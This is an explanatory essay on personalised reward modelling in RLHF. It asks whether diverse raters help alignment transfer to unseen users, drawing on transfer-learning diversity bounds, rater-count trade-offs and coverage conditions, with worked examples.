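# Does training on diverse users make alignment transfer to users never seen before?

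## What would it mean for alignment to carry over to a new user?

Aligning a language model means steering its behaviour towards what people prefer or value. Developers do much of this with human feedback. They show people pairs of responses to the same request, record which response each person prefers, and train the model to produce more of what people chose. The people whose feedback goes into training are called raters. Nearly everyone who later uses the model gave no such feedback and is therefore a new user. The question is whether variety among the raters helps the model serve new users, and if so, which ones and how.

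Pools of raters can be very small. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human labelling for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and Anthropic's HH dataset drew on about 115 people, according to *MixDPO* (2026). PRISM, a dataset designed to recruit widely, has 1,500 participants. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces now generate the data for the most popular models. Lambert's list of open questions in the field includes whether choices made in such a workplace transfer to downstream users, and how many people it takes to represent a population.

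### From choices to a reward

Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data (records of which response a person preferred) and use them to train a reward model, which takes a request x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. As of 2026, RLHF is one stage of a longer training process, and AI models supply some of the judgements that people used to make.

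The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores one response 2 and the other 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first response 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the first response and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

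The language model is trained to maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far its responses have drifted from those of the model it started as. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and gives the reward less influence. At the optimum, the odds of producing response y rather than y′ are the starting odds multiplied by e raised to the power (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) / β, so a small difference in reward can cause a large difference in behaviour.

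### What one reward for everyone costs

Most developers fit a single reward model, called a pooled reward model, to everyone's choices without regard to who made them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the problem with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A language model that always gives the majority's response leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while one that gives each response in proportion to its support leaves all users unhappy about half the time.

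The β in the training objective determines which of these outcomes training comes closer to. A pooled reward model that matches the 51–49 split exactly gives the majority's response a reward that is higher by ln(51/49), or about 0.04. If the language model initially produces the two responses equally often, after training it gives the majority's response 51% of the time with β at 1 and 98% of the time with β at 0.01.

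Barreto and colleagues explain the loss in terms of when the response is chosen. A response chosen before the user is known can please at most 51% of people here, whereas responses chosen after learning each user's preferences can please everyone. With a 95 to 5 split, the figures are 95% and 100%, so the size of the loss depends on how much people disagree. On real data the disagreement can be modest. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) took the five most active annotators in a dataset of summarised Reddit posts and found that the majority's verdict matched each annotator's own on 81% to 87% of pairs.

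### Shared features and personal weights

To tell users apart without training a whole model for each, several groups of researchers factor the reward into two parts:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ is the shared representation, a list of features of a response that the model computes the same way for all users. The user weights w_u are a few numbers that measure how much user u values each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

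An example with two invented features, detail and warmth, shows how this works. Response A is long and technical, with φ = (3, 1). Response B is short and friendly, with φ = (1, 2). Ada likes detail and Ben dislikes it, but both like warmth a little.

| User | Weights (detail, warmth) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | (1, 0.5) | 3.5 | 2 | 82% |
| Ben | (−1, 0.5) | −2.5 | 0 | 8% |

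The same features can represent opposite tastes because the weights can differ in sign. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) doesn't allow this, because it restricts the weights to non-negative numbers that sum to one, so Ben would need a separate feature for brevity. A pooled model fitted to equal numbers of choices by Ada and Ben on this pair would predict 45% for A, which matches neither person's actual rate.

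Response C is as detailed as A but warmer, with φ = (3, 3). Ada and Ben each have a 73% chance of preferring C to A, and a pooled model gets this pair right for both. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) separate shared from individual preferences by writing each user's weights as a population term plus a personal deviation. For Ada and Ben, the population term is (0, 0.5) and the deviations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Applying the population term to the shared features gives the population direction, which is the part of the reward that is the same for everyone.

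Two things can therefore transfer to a new user. The first is what people have in common. If the new user also likes warmth, the population direction is already right for them, and there is no need to ask. The second is the ability to fit an individual, which a model can lack even if it has learned the shared preferences well. Training on Ada and Ben has put a detail feature into φ, so a third person's taste for detail is a single unknown number, which a few of their choices may reveal.

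Only the second requires knowing which rater made which choice. Barreto and colleagues need only an anonymous identifier on each comparison. Without one, the data are a mixture of many people's Bradley-Terry models. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that when each person may have contributed only one comparison, it is impossible to sort the users into groups and estimate a reward for each group.

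### Which new user, and after how much feedback

A reward model can predict preferences well on new text but poorly for new people. Barreto and colleagues distinguish intra-user generalisation, which means predicting known raters' choices on new requests and responses, from inter-user generalisation, which means predicting the choices of anyone in the population. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) makes a similar distinction for federated learning, where many devices train one model together. It measures the drop in performance on new data from participating devices, then the further drop on devices that never took part, and finds the further drop to be significant on six datasets. High accuracy for known raters is therefore weak evidence of accuracy for new users. A stricter test combines new users with new prompts. *Language Model Personalization via Reward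 Factorization* (2025) does this by learning each new user's weights from their choices on the training prompts, then scoring its predictions of their choices on new prompts.

A pooled model can predict new users' choices better than chance. In *PEBS* (2026), one trained on choices by 1,113 PRISM participants correctly predicted 64% of the choices of 278 others. By Barreto and colleagues' account, such a model achieves neither kind of generalisation because it makes the same prediction for every user, but that is too harsh if the aim is only to beat chance.

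New users also vary in how much they differ from the raters. The easiest case is a new user drawn from the same population as the raters, such as a PRISM participant whom the researchers set aside at random. Barreto and colleagues assume this case in their theory, where both the raters and the later users come from one probability distribution.

A new user is harder to serve if they belong to a group that was rare in training. Suppose a group makes up 2% of a population. A random sample of 20 raters has a 67% chance of missing the group entirely, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. Even if the group is sampled in proportion, it supplies only about 2% of the choices, so it has little effect on a pooled model. The shared features may still capture some of the group's particular tastes, in which case a few choices from the new user could be enough to identify them.

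An out-of-population user comes from a group, country or culture that training left out. PRISM's participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, so a farmer who speaks only Amharic is out of population for a model trained on PRISM, no matter how many countries the participants came from. Testing the model on randomly held-out PRISM participants doesn't directly measure how well it would serve the farmer. It can serve the farmer well only if the farmer's preferences resemble the participants' preferences, or at least combine the same features in a new way.

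Each of these people may arrive with some feedback or none. Serving someone with little or no feedback is called the cold-start problem. If there is no feedback and nothing else is known about the person, the factored model can only set the personal deviation to zero and use the population direction. After the person makes a few choices, the model can hold φ fixed and estimate the weights alone, which Barreto and colleagues note is ordinary logistic regression. *PAL* (2024) and Bose and colleagues treat unseen users the same way. Fitting a model from a handful of choices is called few-shot adaptation, but researchers differ widely on what counts as few. Eldagla and colleagues test with 5 to 50 comparisons per new user, and Dong and colleagues test with 30, 100 and 300. Three hundred comparisons is a long questionnaire, so a method that needs that many has not solved the cold-start problem.

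### Four meanings of "diverse"

"Training on diverse users" often just means using more raters, but it can also mean using raters who disagree more. A thousand raters with identical tastes are no more diverse in their preferences than one. Barreto and colleagues vary the number of raters and their disagreement separately in simulation. Each rater either likes or dislikes each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. One setting controls how many raters there are, and another controls the probability that a rater likes any given property. Raters disagree most when this probability is 0.5 and are all the same when it is 1.

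Raters can disagree without covering all the directions in which preferences can vary. If a thousand raters care only about detail, half for it and half against, they disagree as much as possible, but none of their choices depends on warmth, so training does not push φ to include it. The model could then fail to fit a new user who cares only about warmth, even with a hundred of that user's choices. Two raters, one who cares about detail and one who cares about warmth, would cover more directions. The theory of task diversity formalizes this idea in terms of the direction that training covers least.

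"Diverse users" usually means users from a wider range of countries or demographic groups, but even this kind of diversity can serve different aims. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited across many places and groups to widen participation, and also drew samples matching the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. A census-matched sample includes each group in proportion to its share of the population, which suits an estimate of average opinion but may leave too few members of a minority to learn from. Adding a new country also doesn't necessarily add a new preference direction, so whether it does has to be measured.

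### Two comparisons

A claim that diverse training helps new users needs two comparisons, and many experiments make only one.

The first compares a personalised model with a pooled reward model fitted to the same data. An off-the-shelf reward model is too weak a baseline, because any further training on the new dataset may beat it. Eldagla and colleagues found this on Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries. Their personalised model beat the off-the-shelf one by 3 percentage points of held-out accuracy, the share of a person's choices not used in fitting that a model predicts correctly. The gain remained when they set every personal deviation to zero. People's choices are also not fully consistent, which limits what any model could gain. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and a person's own consistency.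 They think that consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9.

The second comparison is between more diverse and less diverse training data of equal size. Size has to be equal because recruiting more raters usually brings in more comparisons, and more data tend to help regardless of who supplies them. *PrefMoE* (2026) raises the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the total number of preference pairs the same. As the pool grew, one method's score stayed nearly flat and another's fell sharply, so extra variety can do harm when a model has no good way to represent it. These experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models, and didn't measure accuracy for new people, but a language model developer could use the same design. For example, the developer could collect 10,000 comparisons from 10 raters and another 10,000 from 1,000 raters, train a model on each set, and test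 both models on the same new users.

Neither comparison can replace the other. If a personalised model beats a pooled one, fitting individuals helps, but it might help just as much after training on a narrow set of raters. If diverse data improve a pooled model, they do so by producing a better population direction, because a pooled model doesn't fit individuals. Showing that diverse data improve the ability to fit individuals requires training both kinds of model on both diverse and narrow data, and finding that personalisation helps new users more after the diverse training.

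## Why should varied training tasks help with a new task?

The mathematics of task diversity comes from transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned from some tasks to another. A task can be any prediction problem, such as recognising one species of bird in photographs or predicting one person's choices. As in the factored reward, tasks share a set of features and differ only in how they use them. Varied tasks help because the model has to infer the features from the answers, and each task's answers reveal only the part of the features that the task uses.

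### Learn the features, freeze them, fit the new task

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) analyses a two-stage procedure. There are t training tasks with n examples each. In task j, the answer for an input x comes from f_j(h(x)), with some noise, where h is the shared representation (φ in the reward formula) and f_j is a function specific to that task, such as a set of weights. First, the algorithm chooses one h and all the functions f_1, …, f_t together to minimise the average loss over all nt examples. It then freezes h and uses m examples of a new task to fit only that task's function.

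Tripuraneni and colleagues' main result limits the excess error on the new task, which is the expected loss of the fitted predictor minus that of the true one. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

(1/ν) · √((C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t)) + √(C(F) / m)

- H is the set of representations the algorithm can choose from, and C(H) measures how complex that set is. For simple families, C is roughly the number of adjustable parameters.
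- F is the set of task-specific functions, and C(F) is its complexity. It is usually far smaller than C(H).
- ν (the Greek letter nu) is the diversity of the training tasks. A larger ν gives a lower limit.

The term with ν is the error from learning the representation imperfectly. The term with m is the error from fitting the new task's function from m examples. Suppose C(H) is 10,000 and C(F) is 10. The representation error, before dividing by ν, is then as follows.

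| Training tasks (t) | Examples per task (n) | Total examples | Representation cost × ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 thousand | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 0.045 |

These numbers omit constants, so they are useful only for comparison. Going from a thousand tasks to a million barely helps, because each training task has its own function to estimate, and only that task's n examples help estimate it. This leaves an error term of √(C(F)/n) that more tasks cannot remove. Collecting ten times as many examples from each of the thousand tasks helps more, and uses a hundredth of the data that a million tasks would require.

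Transfer reduces the number of examples needed for the new task. A model that learned the new task alone would have to learn both h and f from the same m examples, and its error would scale as √((C(H) + C(F))/m). With these complexities, it would need about 1,000 times as many examples to match the error of a model that only had to fit f.

### Diversity as the least covered direction

Tripuraneni and colleagues define ν by comparing two measures of how much the loss rises when a candidate representation h′ replaces the true representation h. For each training task, they find the function that works best on top of h′ and calculate how much higher the loss is than with the true h and the true function. The average increase over the training tasks is the task-averaged representation difference. The largest increase over all the new tasks the model might face is the worst-case representation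 difference.

Training can push down only the average. The training tasks have diversity ν if, for every candidate h′,

worst-case difference ≤ (task-averaged difference) / ν

The full definition also allows a small additive error. If the average is 0.01 and ν is 0.1, the representation can add at most 0.1 to the loss on any new task. If ν is 0.001, the limit is 10, which may be too high to guarantee anything.

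This definition works for any kind of task function, but it is more concrete when the functions are linear, so that each task is a list of weights on r shared features. These lists form the rows of the task matrix A. Up to a constant, ν is then the smallest singular value of AᵀA/t, which equals the square of A's smallest singular value divided by t. Each direction in the space of features has an average squared weight across the training tasks, and the smallest of these averages determines ν. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) extends the same condition to a more general kind of task and weights each direction by how much the shared features vary along it.

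Suppose Ada and Ben are two tasks, with weights (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5) on detail and warmth. The average squared weight is 1 for detail and 0.25 for warmth, and no direction between the two has a smaller average, so ν is 0.25. Adding a thousand copies of each task doesn't change ν. With copies of Ada alone, ν is zero, even though Ada cares about both features. Ada always gives detail twice the weight of warmth, so a representation with a single feature, detail plus half of warmth, would account for every choice Ada makes but could not represent Ben.

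Variety can also raise ν only so far. If every task's weights have length one, the averages over r perpendicular directions add up to one, so ν, the smallest of them, cannot exceed 1/r. With ten features, ν is at most 0.1. It reaches that limit only when the tasks cover all ten directions equally, and further variety cannot raise it after that.

### A direction that no training task uses

Suppose there are three independent features with equal variance. Every training task has weights of the form (a, b, 0), so they all lie in the plane of the first two features. The new task has weights (0.6, 0, 0.8).

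The third feature has no effect on any training answer, so a representation that drops it or replaces it with noise has exactly the same training loss as the true one. With such a representation, the closest the model can get to the new task is (0.6, 0, 0). The squared length of the new task is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the missing part contributes 0.64, so 64% of the signal is lost. More examples of the new task can't recover it, because the frozen representation doesn't contain the third feature. More training tasks don't help either if they lie in the same plane, because the average squared weight on the third direction stays at zero and the bound stays infinite.

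Even after losing 64% of the signal, the truncated predictor is right about 70% of the time if the features follow a normal distribution and the question is only whether the task's true value is positive or negative. This is well above the 50% expected by chance, so the fault is easy to miss.

A new task of (0.8, 0.6, 0) would lose nothing, even if no training task resembled it, because it combines directions that the training tasks cover. The new task therefore only has to lie in the span of the training tasks.

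Covering the third direction slightly is better than not covering it, but it takes much more data than covering all three equally. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 training tasks point along it, the rest are spread evenly over the plane, and all weights have length one. Then ν is 0.01, compared with 0.33 if the tasks covered all three directions equally. The part of the error bound that comes from learning the representation falls with the square root of the number of training examples, so making up for that difference takes about a thousand times as many examples. Since this is an upper bound, a particular problem may need fewer. A model may also have already learned the third feature from earlier training on other data. In that case, the training tasks didn't teach it, and nothing in them would stop the model from losing it.

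### More tasks or more examples per task

An earlier paper, *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015), gives a less hopeful result. It assumes that every task, old or new, is drawn independently from one probability distribution, called an environment. For typical families of representations, the error from learning the representation then falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of training tasks, and extra examples per task do not make it fall faster.

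They explain why with an extreme case in which each task consists of a single input with a single fixed answer. A thousand examples of such a task repeat one fact, so t tasks contain only t facts, however large n is. No method can do better under the environment assumption alone, because that assumption allows cases like this. Tripuraneni and colleagues exclude them by requiring that the tasks be diverse and all draw inputs from the same distribution. Under these assumptions, the error from learning h falls as the total number of examples, nt, grows.

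The older result is still useful because it covers the average new task from the environment without requiring the true representation to be among the candidates. If an environment produces only tasks in the plane of two features, the guarantee holds for those tasks, but the task (0.6, 0, 0.8) will never come up. If tasks outside the plane come up rarely, a model can do badly on all of them and still have a low average error. Diversity in the sense of ν gives a guarantee that covers rare tasks too.

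Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, worked out the linear case with squared error. The raw inputs have d dimensions and the representation compresses them to k. In proportion to the noise, the excess error is about

dk/(nt) + k/m with transfer, against d/m without it

With d = 1,000, k = 10, 100 training tasks of 5,000 examples each, and 100 examples of the new task, the sum with transfer is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, compared with 10 when learning from scratch. The diversity condition requires ν to be of order 1/k, which is close to its maximum. The rate applies to a new task drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't strongly favour any direction. For one particular new task, the guarantee can be weaker by a factor of up to k.

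Tripuraneni and colleagues find a similar saving for logistic regression, which passes a linear score through the same function σ as the Bradley-Terry model. With enough training data, the error on the new task scales as √(r/m) instead of √(d/m). If there are ten features and a thousand raw dimensions, the new task needs about a hundredth as many examples as it would if learned from the raw dimensions.

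Both linear results require n to be larger than d, up to constants, so each training task must supply about as many examples as it would take to learn that task alone. Only the new task can be learned from fewer examples. If each training task is a single person, that is a lot of data to need from each one. Maurer and colleagues instead call for a great many tasks. For a simple classification problem, they suggest that t should be well above k²d, which here is 100,000.

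### What the guarantee depends on

The most important assumption is that H, the set of representations the algorithm can choose from, contains the true one, and that the new task is a function of the same features. If the new task also depends on humour, and no representation in H can measure humour, part of the error remains whatever the values of t, n and m. In the out-of-plane case, adding training tasks that use the third direction would have solved the problem, but here adding tasks that depend on humour wouldn't help. *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning* (Chan, Pereida and Bergstra, 2023) includes this kind of error in its bound for agents that learn by copying an expert. The bound contains a constant for how far the available policies fall short of the expert's, and no amount of data reduces it.

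The proof also assumes that all tasks, including the new one, have the same distribution of inputs. Suppose every long answer in the training data is also detailed. A feature that measures length then gives the same results as one that measures detail on every training input. If the new task includes long answers with no detail, the length feature fails. Varying the training tasks doesn't prevent this, because they all use the same inputs. Training needs variety both in what people want and in the answers they judge, and ν measures only the first.

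Du and colleagues relax this assumption for linear representations. They require the training inputs to vary at least c times as much as the new task's inputs in every direction, for some fraction c. The amount of training data that may be needed to learn the representation grows as 1/c, so if the training inputs vary a tenth as much as the new ones in some direction, the model may need ten times the data. If they don't vary at all in a direction where the new inputs do, the guarantee no longer holds. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) makes a related assumption, that every kind of input in the new task also appears in the training tasks. The paper calls this a strong assumption, especially for unstructured data, and leaves relaxing it to future work.

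The theorems also make two assumptions about the algorithm. The first is that training finds the representation that minimises the training loss, but gradient-based training of a neural network may not find it. The second is that the representation stays frozen for the new task, but developers often adjust it slightly too. Tripuraneni and colleagues list this kind of fine-tuning as future work. Fine-tuning might recover a missing direction, but the m new examples would then have to supply some of the information that the training tasks were supposed to provide.

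### When the task functions are not linear

With linear task functions, r well-chosen tasks are enough to cover r features. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, show that other functions can require far more. They consider tasks that output zero unless the features point almost exactly in one particular direction. A single unit of a neural network with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, can behave like this. Each task then gives information about only a small patch of the feature space. The number of separate patches grows exponentially with the number of features, so the number of tasks needed for diversity is at least on the order of 2^r. For 30 features, 2^r is over a billion, whereas 30 linear tasks could be enough. With fewer tasks than diversity requires, a representation can have no error on any training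 task and still fail on a new one.

They extend the argument using the eluder dimension, a quantity from reinforcement learning. In their version, it is the number of tasks on which two representations must nearly agree before they are guaranteed to nearly agree on every task. If the number of training tasks, t, is below the eluder dimension, there can be a representation whose error on some new task is at least t/2 times its average error on the training tasks. Adding a training task then lowers the average error but doesn't guarantee a lower error on the worst new task.

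Transfer also depends on whether the training tasks are simpler or more complex than the new one. Xu and Tewari prove that if the training tasks are linear and diverse, the representation also serves a new task that needs a deeper network on top, though the strength of the guarantee depends on that network's depth and steepness. If the training tasks instead use more flexible functions, those functions can absorb errors in the representation that a simpler new task cannot correct. This favours linear designs like the factored reward.

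Xu and Tewari also ran simulations that separate the variety of tasks from the amount of data. They trained small networks to predict several outputs from each input, treated each output as a task, and kept the number of inputs times the number of outputs at 4,000. As the number of outputs grew, the average error on a new task over 100 runs fell, and the error varied less between runs. This is direct evidence that variety helps when the total amount of data stays the same, though only in a toy problem they built to have shared features. When they made the training functions nonlinear, transfer did not significantly improve on learning the new task alone, and with two or three nonlinear layers it did worse.

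### When more variety did not help

Experiments on image recognition seem to contradict the theory. Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, studied methods that train on many small tasks so that they can learn a new one from very few examples. In a typical task, the model had to tell five kinds of image apart after seeing one example of each. The researchers trained six models on four datasets with eight ways of choosing the training tasks, and tested them on the same 1,024 held-out tasks. The usual way is to choose the classes for each task at random. Two of the alternatives picked classes that were as unlike each other as possible. This raised the researchers' diversity score more than twelvefold but brought no significant improvement, and one of the two sometimes made results worse. Repeating a single batch of tasks throughout training had a diversity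 score of zero, yet its results were close to those of random choice.

The score in these experiments measures the volume that the classes span in the space of an already trained image model. It differs from ν because volume can grow a great deal while the least covered direction stays where it was. Repetition also doesn't necessarily leave directions uncovered. For one of the models, a batch held 32 tasks. If each task uses five classes chosen at random from the 64 training classes in miniImageNet, a single batch contains about 93% of the classes on average. A model that trains on this batch repeatedly, with fresh images each time, therefore still sees most of the classes. The results fit the ceiling on ν, since more spread adds little once training covers the directions that the test tasks need. But they count against the looser belief that more variety, by any measure, makes a model better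 at new tasks.

Variety can also make agents worse at continuing to learn, an effect the theory leaves out. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents by trial and error on one set of tasks and then moved them to others. As the number of layouts, objects or other variations in the original set grew, the initial drop in success on the next set shrank towards zero. But when the agents continued through a sequence of task sets, those with the most varied tasks learned the least, and changing the size of the network did not fix this. An experiment that measures only how well agents do when they first meet new tasks can therefore miss a loss in their ability to keep learning.

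In practice, researchers cannot check ν directly because it depends on the true features, which training is meant to find. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no practical way to measure task diversity before training. In their tests on four simulated control problems, agents generally copied the expert better after pretraining on more tasks, and in the two harder problems the pretrained agents beat agents trained only on the new task. But each added task also brought more demonstrations, so these tests do not separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

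## What changes when the tasks are people?

When the tasks are people, each training task is one rater's preferences, and each example is a label recording which of two responses that rater preferred. Developers can't choose these tasks freely because they have to recruit raters from some population. They also get limited data for each task, since few raters will label thousands of pairs. With a fixed budget, recruiting more raters means buying fewer labels from each.

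### Why more labels from the same raters stop helping

Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that puts numbers on this choice. They draw m raters at random from a population and collect n labels from each. A reward model's training loss is its average loss on those labels, and its population loss is its expected loss over all users. For a model fixed in advance, the two losses differ, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most

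(1/(3m)) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

- W is the variance within a person. It measures how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, averaged over people.
- B is the variance between people. It measures how much people's average losses differ from each other.

The loss here is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The variance of one rater's average loss is W/n + B. Collecting more labels from the same rater shrinks W/n because it gives a more precise estimate of that rater's average. It doesn't change B, which comes from differences between raters, and averaging out those differences requires recruiting more raters.

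Suppose W is 0.05, B is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so that the bound holds with 95% probability.

| Raters (m) | Labels from each (n) | Total labels | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.024 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.053 |

Spreading a thousand labels over more people lowers the bound from 0.30 to 0.024. With a hundred raters, going from ten labels each to an unlimited number lowers it only from 0.057 to 0.053. About 234 raters giving one label each would match a hundred raters giving unlimited labels each.

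Part of that 0.053 is slack in the inequality, which would still give 0.025 if both variances were zero. But there would be a floor even without the slack, because with B at 0.02, the average loss of a hundred randomly drawn raters has a standard deviation of √(0.02/100), or about 0.014, however many labels each rater gives.

For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when n is 1, so Barreto and colleagues suggest collecting each label from a different rater, though they note that this may not always be feasible.

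### One label cannot reveal a person's weights

This advice is compatible with the bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues, which requires many examples from each task, because the two bounds deal with different problems. Estimating the average loss of an existing model doesn't require knowing any one rater well. Fitting a separate function for each task requires more labels per rater, since a single label can't determine ten user weights.

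When Barreto and colleagues extend their bound to a model that training selects, fitting individual raters loosens the bound again. Here g becomes ln(2N/δ), where N is roughly the number of meaningfully different models that training can choose from. Making N a million times larger adds only about 14 to g, so the bound can remain useful with a large shared representation. Separate weights for every rater are a bigger problem because N then grows with the number of raters. If each rater has ten weights and each weight has 100 distinguishable settings, every rater adds about 46 to g. The bound then stays above 30 however many raters take part, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1.

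To get a guarantee for new users, they treat the fitting as part of the model. For any person, the model draws a few of their labels, fits the weights to those labels, and predicts a different one. The shared representation is now the only free part of the model, so g no longer grows with the number of raters, and the bound applies to new users after fitting. This works only if training follows the same procedure. Barreto and colleagues describe training that fits the features and all the raters' weights together, in which case the bound directly covers only known raters.

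The procedure also rules out the design with one label per rater. If fitting takes 30 labels per rater and scoring the prediction takes one more, 1,000 labels cover only 32 raters. With the same variances as before, the bound is then about 0.17 instead of 0.024. Developers could use the same labels more efficiently by rotating which ones they use for fitting and which for scoring, but they would still have only 32 people.

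Personalisation can also change B. A pooled reward model may have a low loss for people in the majority and a high loss for everyone else, which makes B large. A personalised model that fits both groups equally well has a B near zero and a lower best achievable loss. If everyone has the same preferences, personalisation brings neither benefit. Its larger class of models only raises g, and the personalised model may need more data to match the pooled one.

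### New users must come from the same population

The bound covers only new users from the same distribution as the raters, because B measures only differences among people who could have been recruited. For users outside that population, the difference between the training loss and their loss can be any size.

Even within the population, the guarantee applies only to the average loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 for 98% of people and 0.9 for the other 2%. The population loss is 0.116, and B is only about 0.013, so a few thousand labels from different people would be enough to confirm that the model does well on average. If the model were released in a country where everyone resembled the 2%, its loss would be 0.9.

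The number of raters also does not determine which preferences they cover. A guarantee for someone unlike the raters has to depend on the directions of the raters' weights, just as ν depended on the directions of the task weights in the general case.

### Covering the directions that change the best response

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proposes such a condition. Personalised methods beat pooled ones in some experiments but not in others, so Kang asks when a model that learns from many users at once will settle on the right response for each of them.

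In this setting, the model learns in rounds. In each round, a user drawn at random from a fixed, finite list makes a request, and the model samples a few responses, favouring those it currently scores highly for that user. The user picks one. The model then refits the shared representation and everyone's user weights to all the choices so far. It learns greedily, meaning it never tries a response just to gain information.

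Kang measures failure by regret, which is the reward of the user's best response minus the reward of the model's top-ranked response. If Ada's best response is worth 3.5 to her and the model's top-ranked response is worth 2, the regret for that round is 1.5. Total regret is the sum over T rounds.

Kang states two theorems. If the users' weights cover every direction of reward that can change which response is best, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long learning continues. If they don't, then for any learner in a broad class, the worst-case total regret grows at least in proportion to log T, where T is the number of rounds. Log T grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand rounds and a million, so even without full coverage the average regret per round could fall towards zero.

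Total regret can stay bounded under the assumption that, for every user and nearly every request, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed margin. If the margin is 1, estimated rewards that are all off by less than 0.5 still put the best response first, and regret is zero. The chance of a larger error falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the sum of those chances is finite. Real responses are often nearly tied, but Kang defends the assumption by treating differences too small to notice as no difference.

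The condition itself compares the true features φ with a candidate φ′. Let g be the error φ′ − φ on some response. If user u has weights w_u, the error changes that user's reward by w_u · g. The average of its square over users is

gᵀGg, where G is the average of w_u w_uᵀ over users

G is the same matrix, AᵀA/t, whose smallest eigenvalue gives ν up to a constant. Kang considers candidates whose user weights are almost right but whose features still lead to wrong recommendations. The condition holds if, for all such candidates, the average of gᵀGg over requests and responses stays above some positive number as the error in the weights shrinks to zero. In that case, any feature error that leads to wrong recommendations also changes some users' rewards and therefore their choices, so more data will reveal it.

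Full-rank user weights are enough to ensure that every error in the features changes at least one user's reward. If G has full rank, its smallest eigenvalue is positive, and gᵀGg is at least that eigenvalue times the squared length of g. For Ada and Ben, with weights (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), that eigenvalue is 0.25, so any error in detail or warmth changes the reward for at least one of them.

Full rank is more than the condition requires, because some errors never change which response is best. Suppose politeness is a third feature, and an error in it could change the difference in score between any two responses by at most 0.3. If the best response always scores at least 1 higher than any other, it stays best despite the error. The model can then recommend correctly even if users' choices reveal nothing about politeness.

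### Users who took part cannot fail the condition

For the people on the list, though, the condition always holds under Kang's assumptions. If none of them gives any weight to humour, an error in the humour feature doesn't change their rewards, so it can't change which response is best for them.

The proofs in the appendix also imply that the diversity condition can't explain why personalisation sometimes fails. For learning from a fixed dataset, Kang proves without assuming diversity that any model with positive regret has a measurably higher loss than the true model. Another theorem there shows that this gap in loss is equivalent to the diversity condition. The case in which regret grows with log T therefore never occurs.

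Full rank matters for a user who joins later. The theorems don't cover that user, because they assume that everyone on the list takes part in learning. Extending them to a new user requires the further argument that the features are already known and only the new user's weights remain to be fitted.

Ada and Ben show how the argument works. Suppose the model has learned their rewards, R_Ada and R_Ben, exactly. Subtracting one from the other and halving the result gives detail, and adding them gives warmth. Cleo, who gave no feedback in training, has weights (0.2, 1). Her reward for any response is then

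0.2 × detail + 1 × warmth = 1.1 × R_Ada + 0.9 × R_Ben

Cleo's tastes differ from those of both raters, but the model can represent them with two numbers, which it can estimate from her choices. The same algebra works for any number of features, provided the raters' weights have full rank. If Cleo also cares about humour and neither rater does, no combination of their rewards includes humour. The model could then have zero regret for Ada and Ben and still be unable to represent Cleo's tastes.

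Unlike the bound of Barreto and colleagues, this argument doesn't require new users to come from the same distribution as the raters. A model can serve a person from a country left out of training if that person's weights combine directions that the raters covered. But the features must also work on that person's requests. Kang assumes that everyone's requests come from one distribution, so the theory gives no guarantee for requests in a language that never appeared in training.

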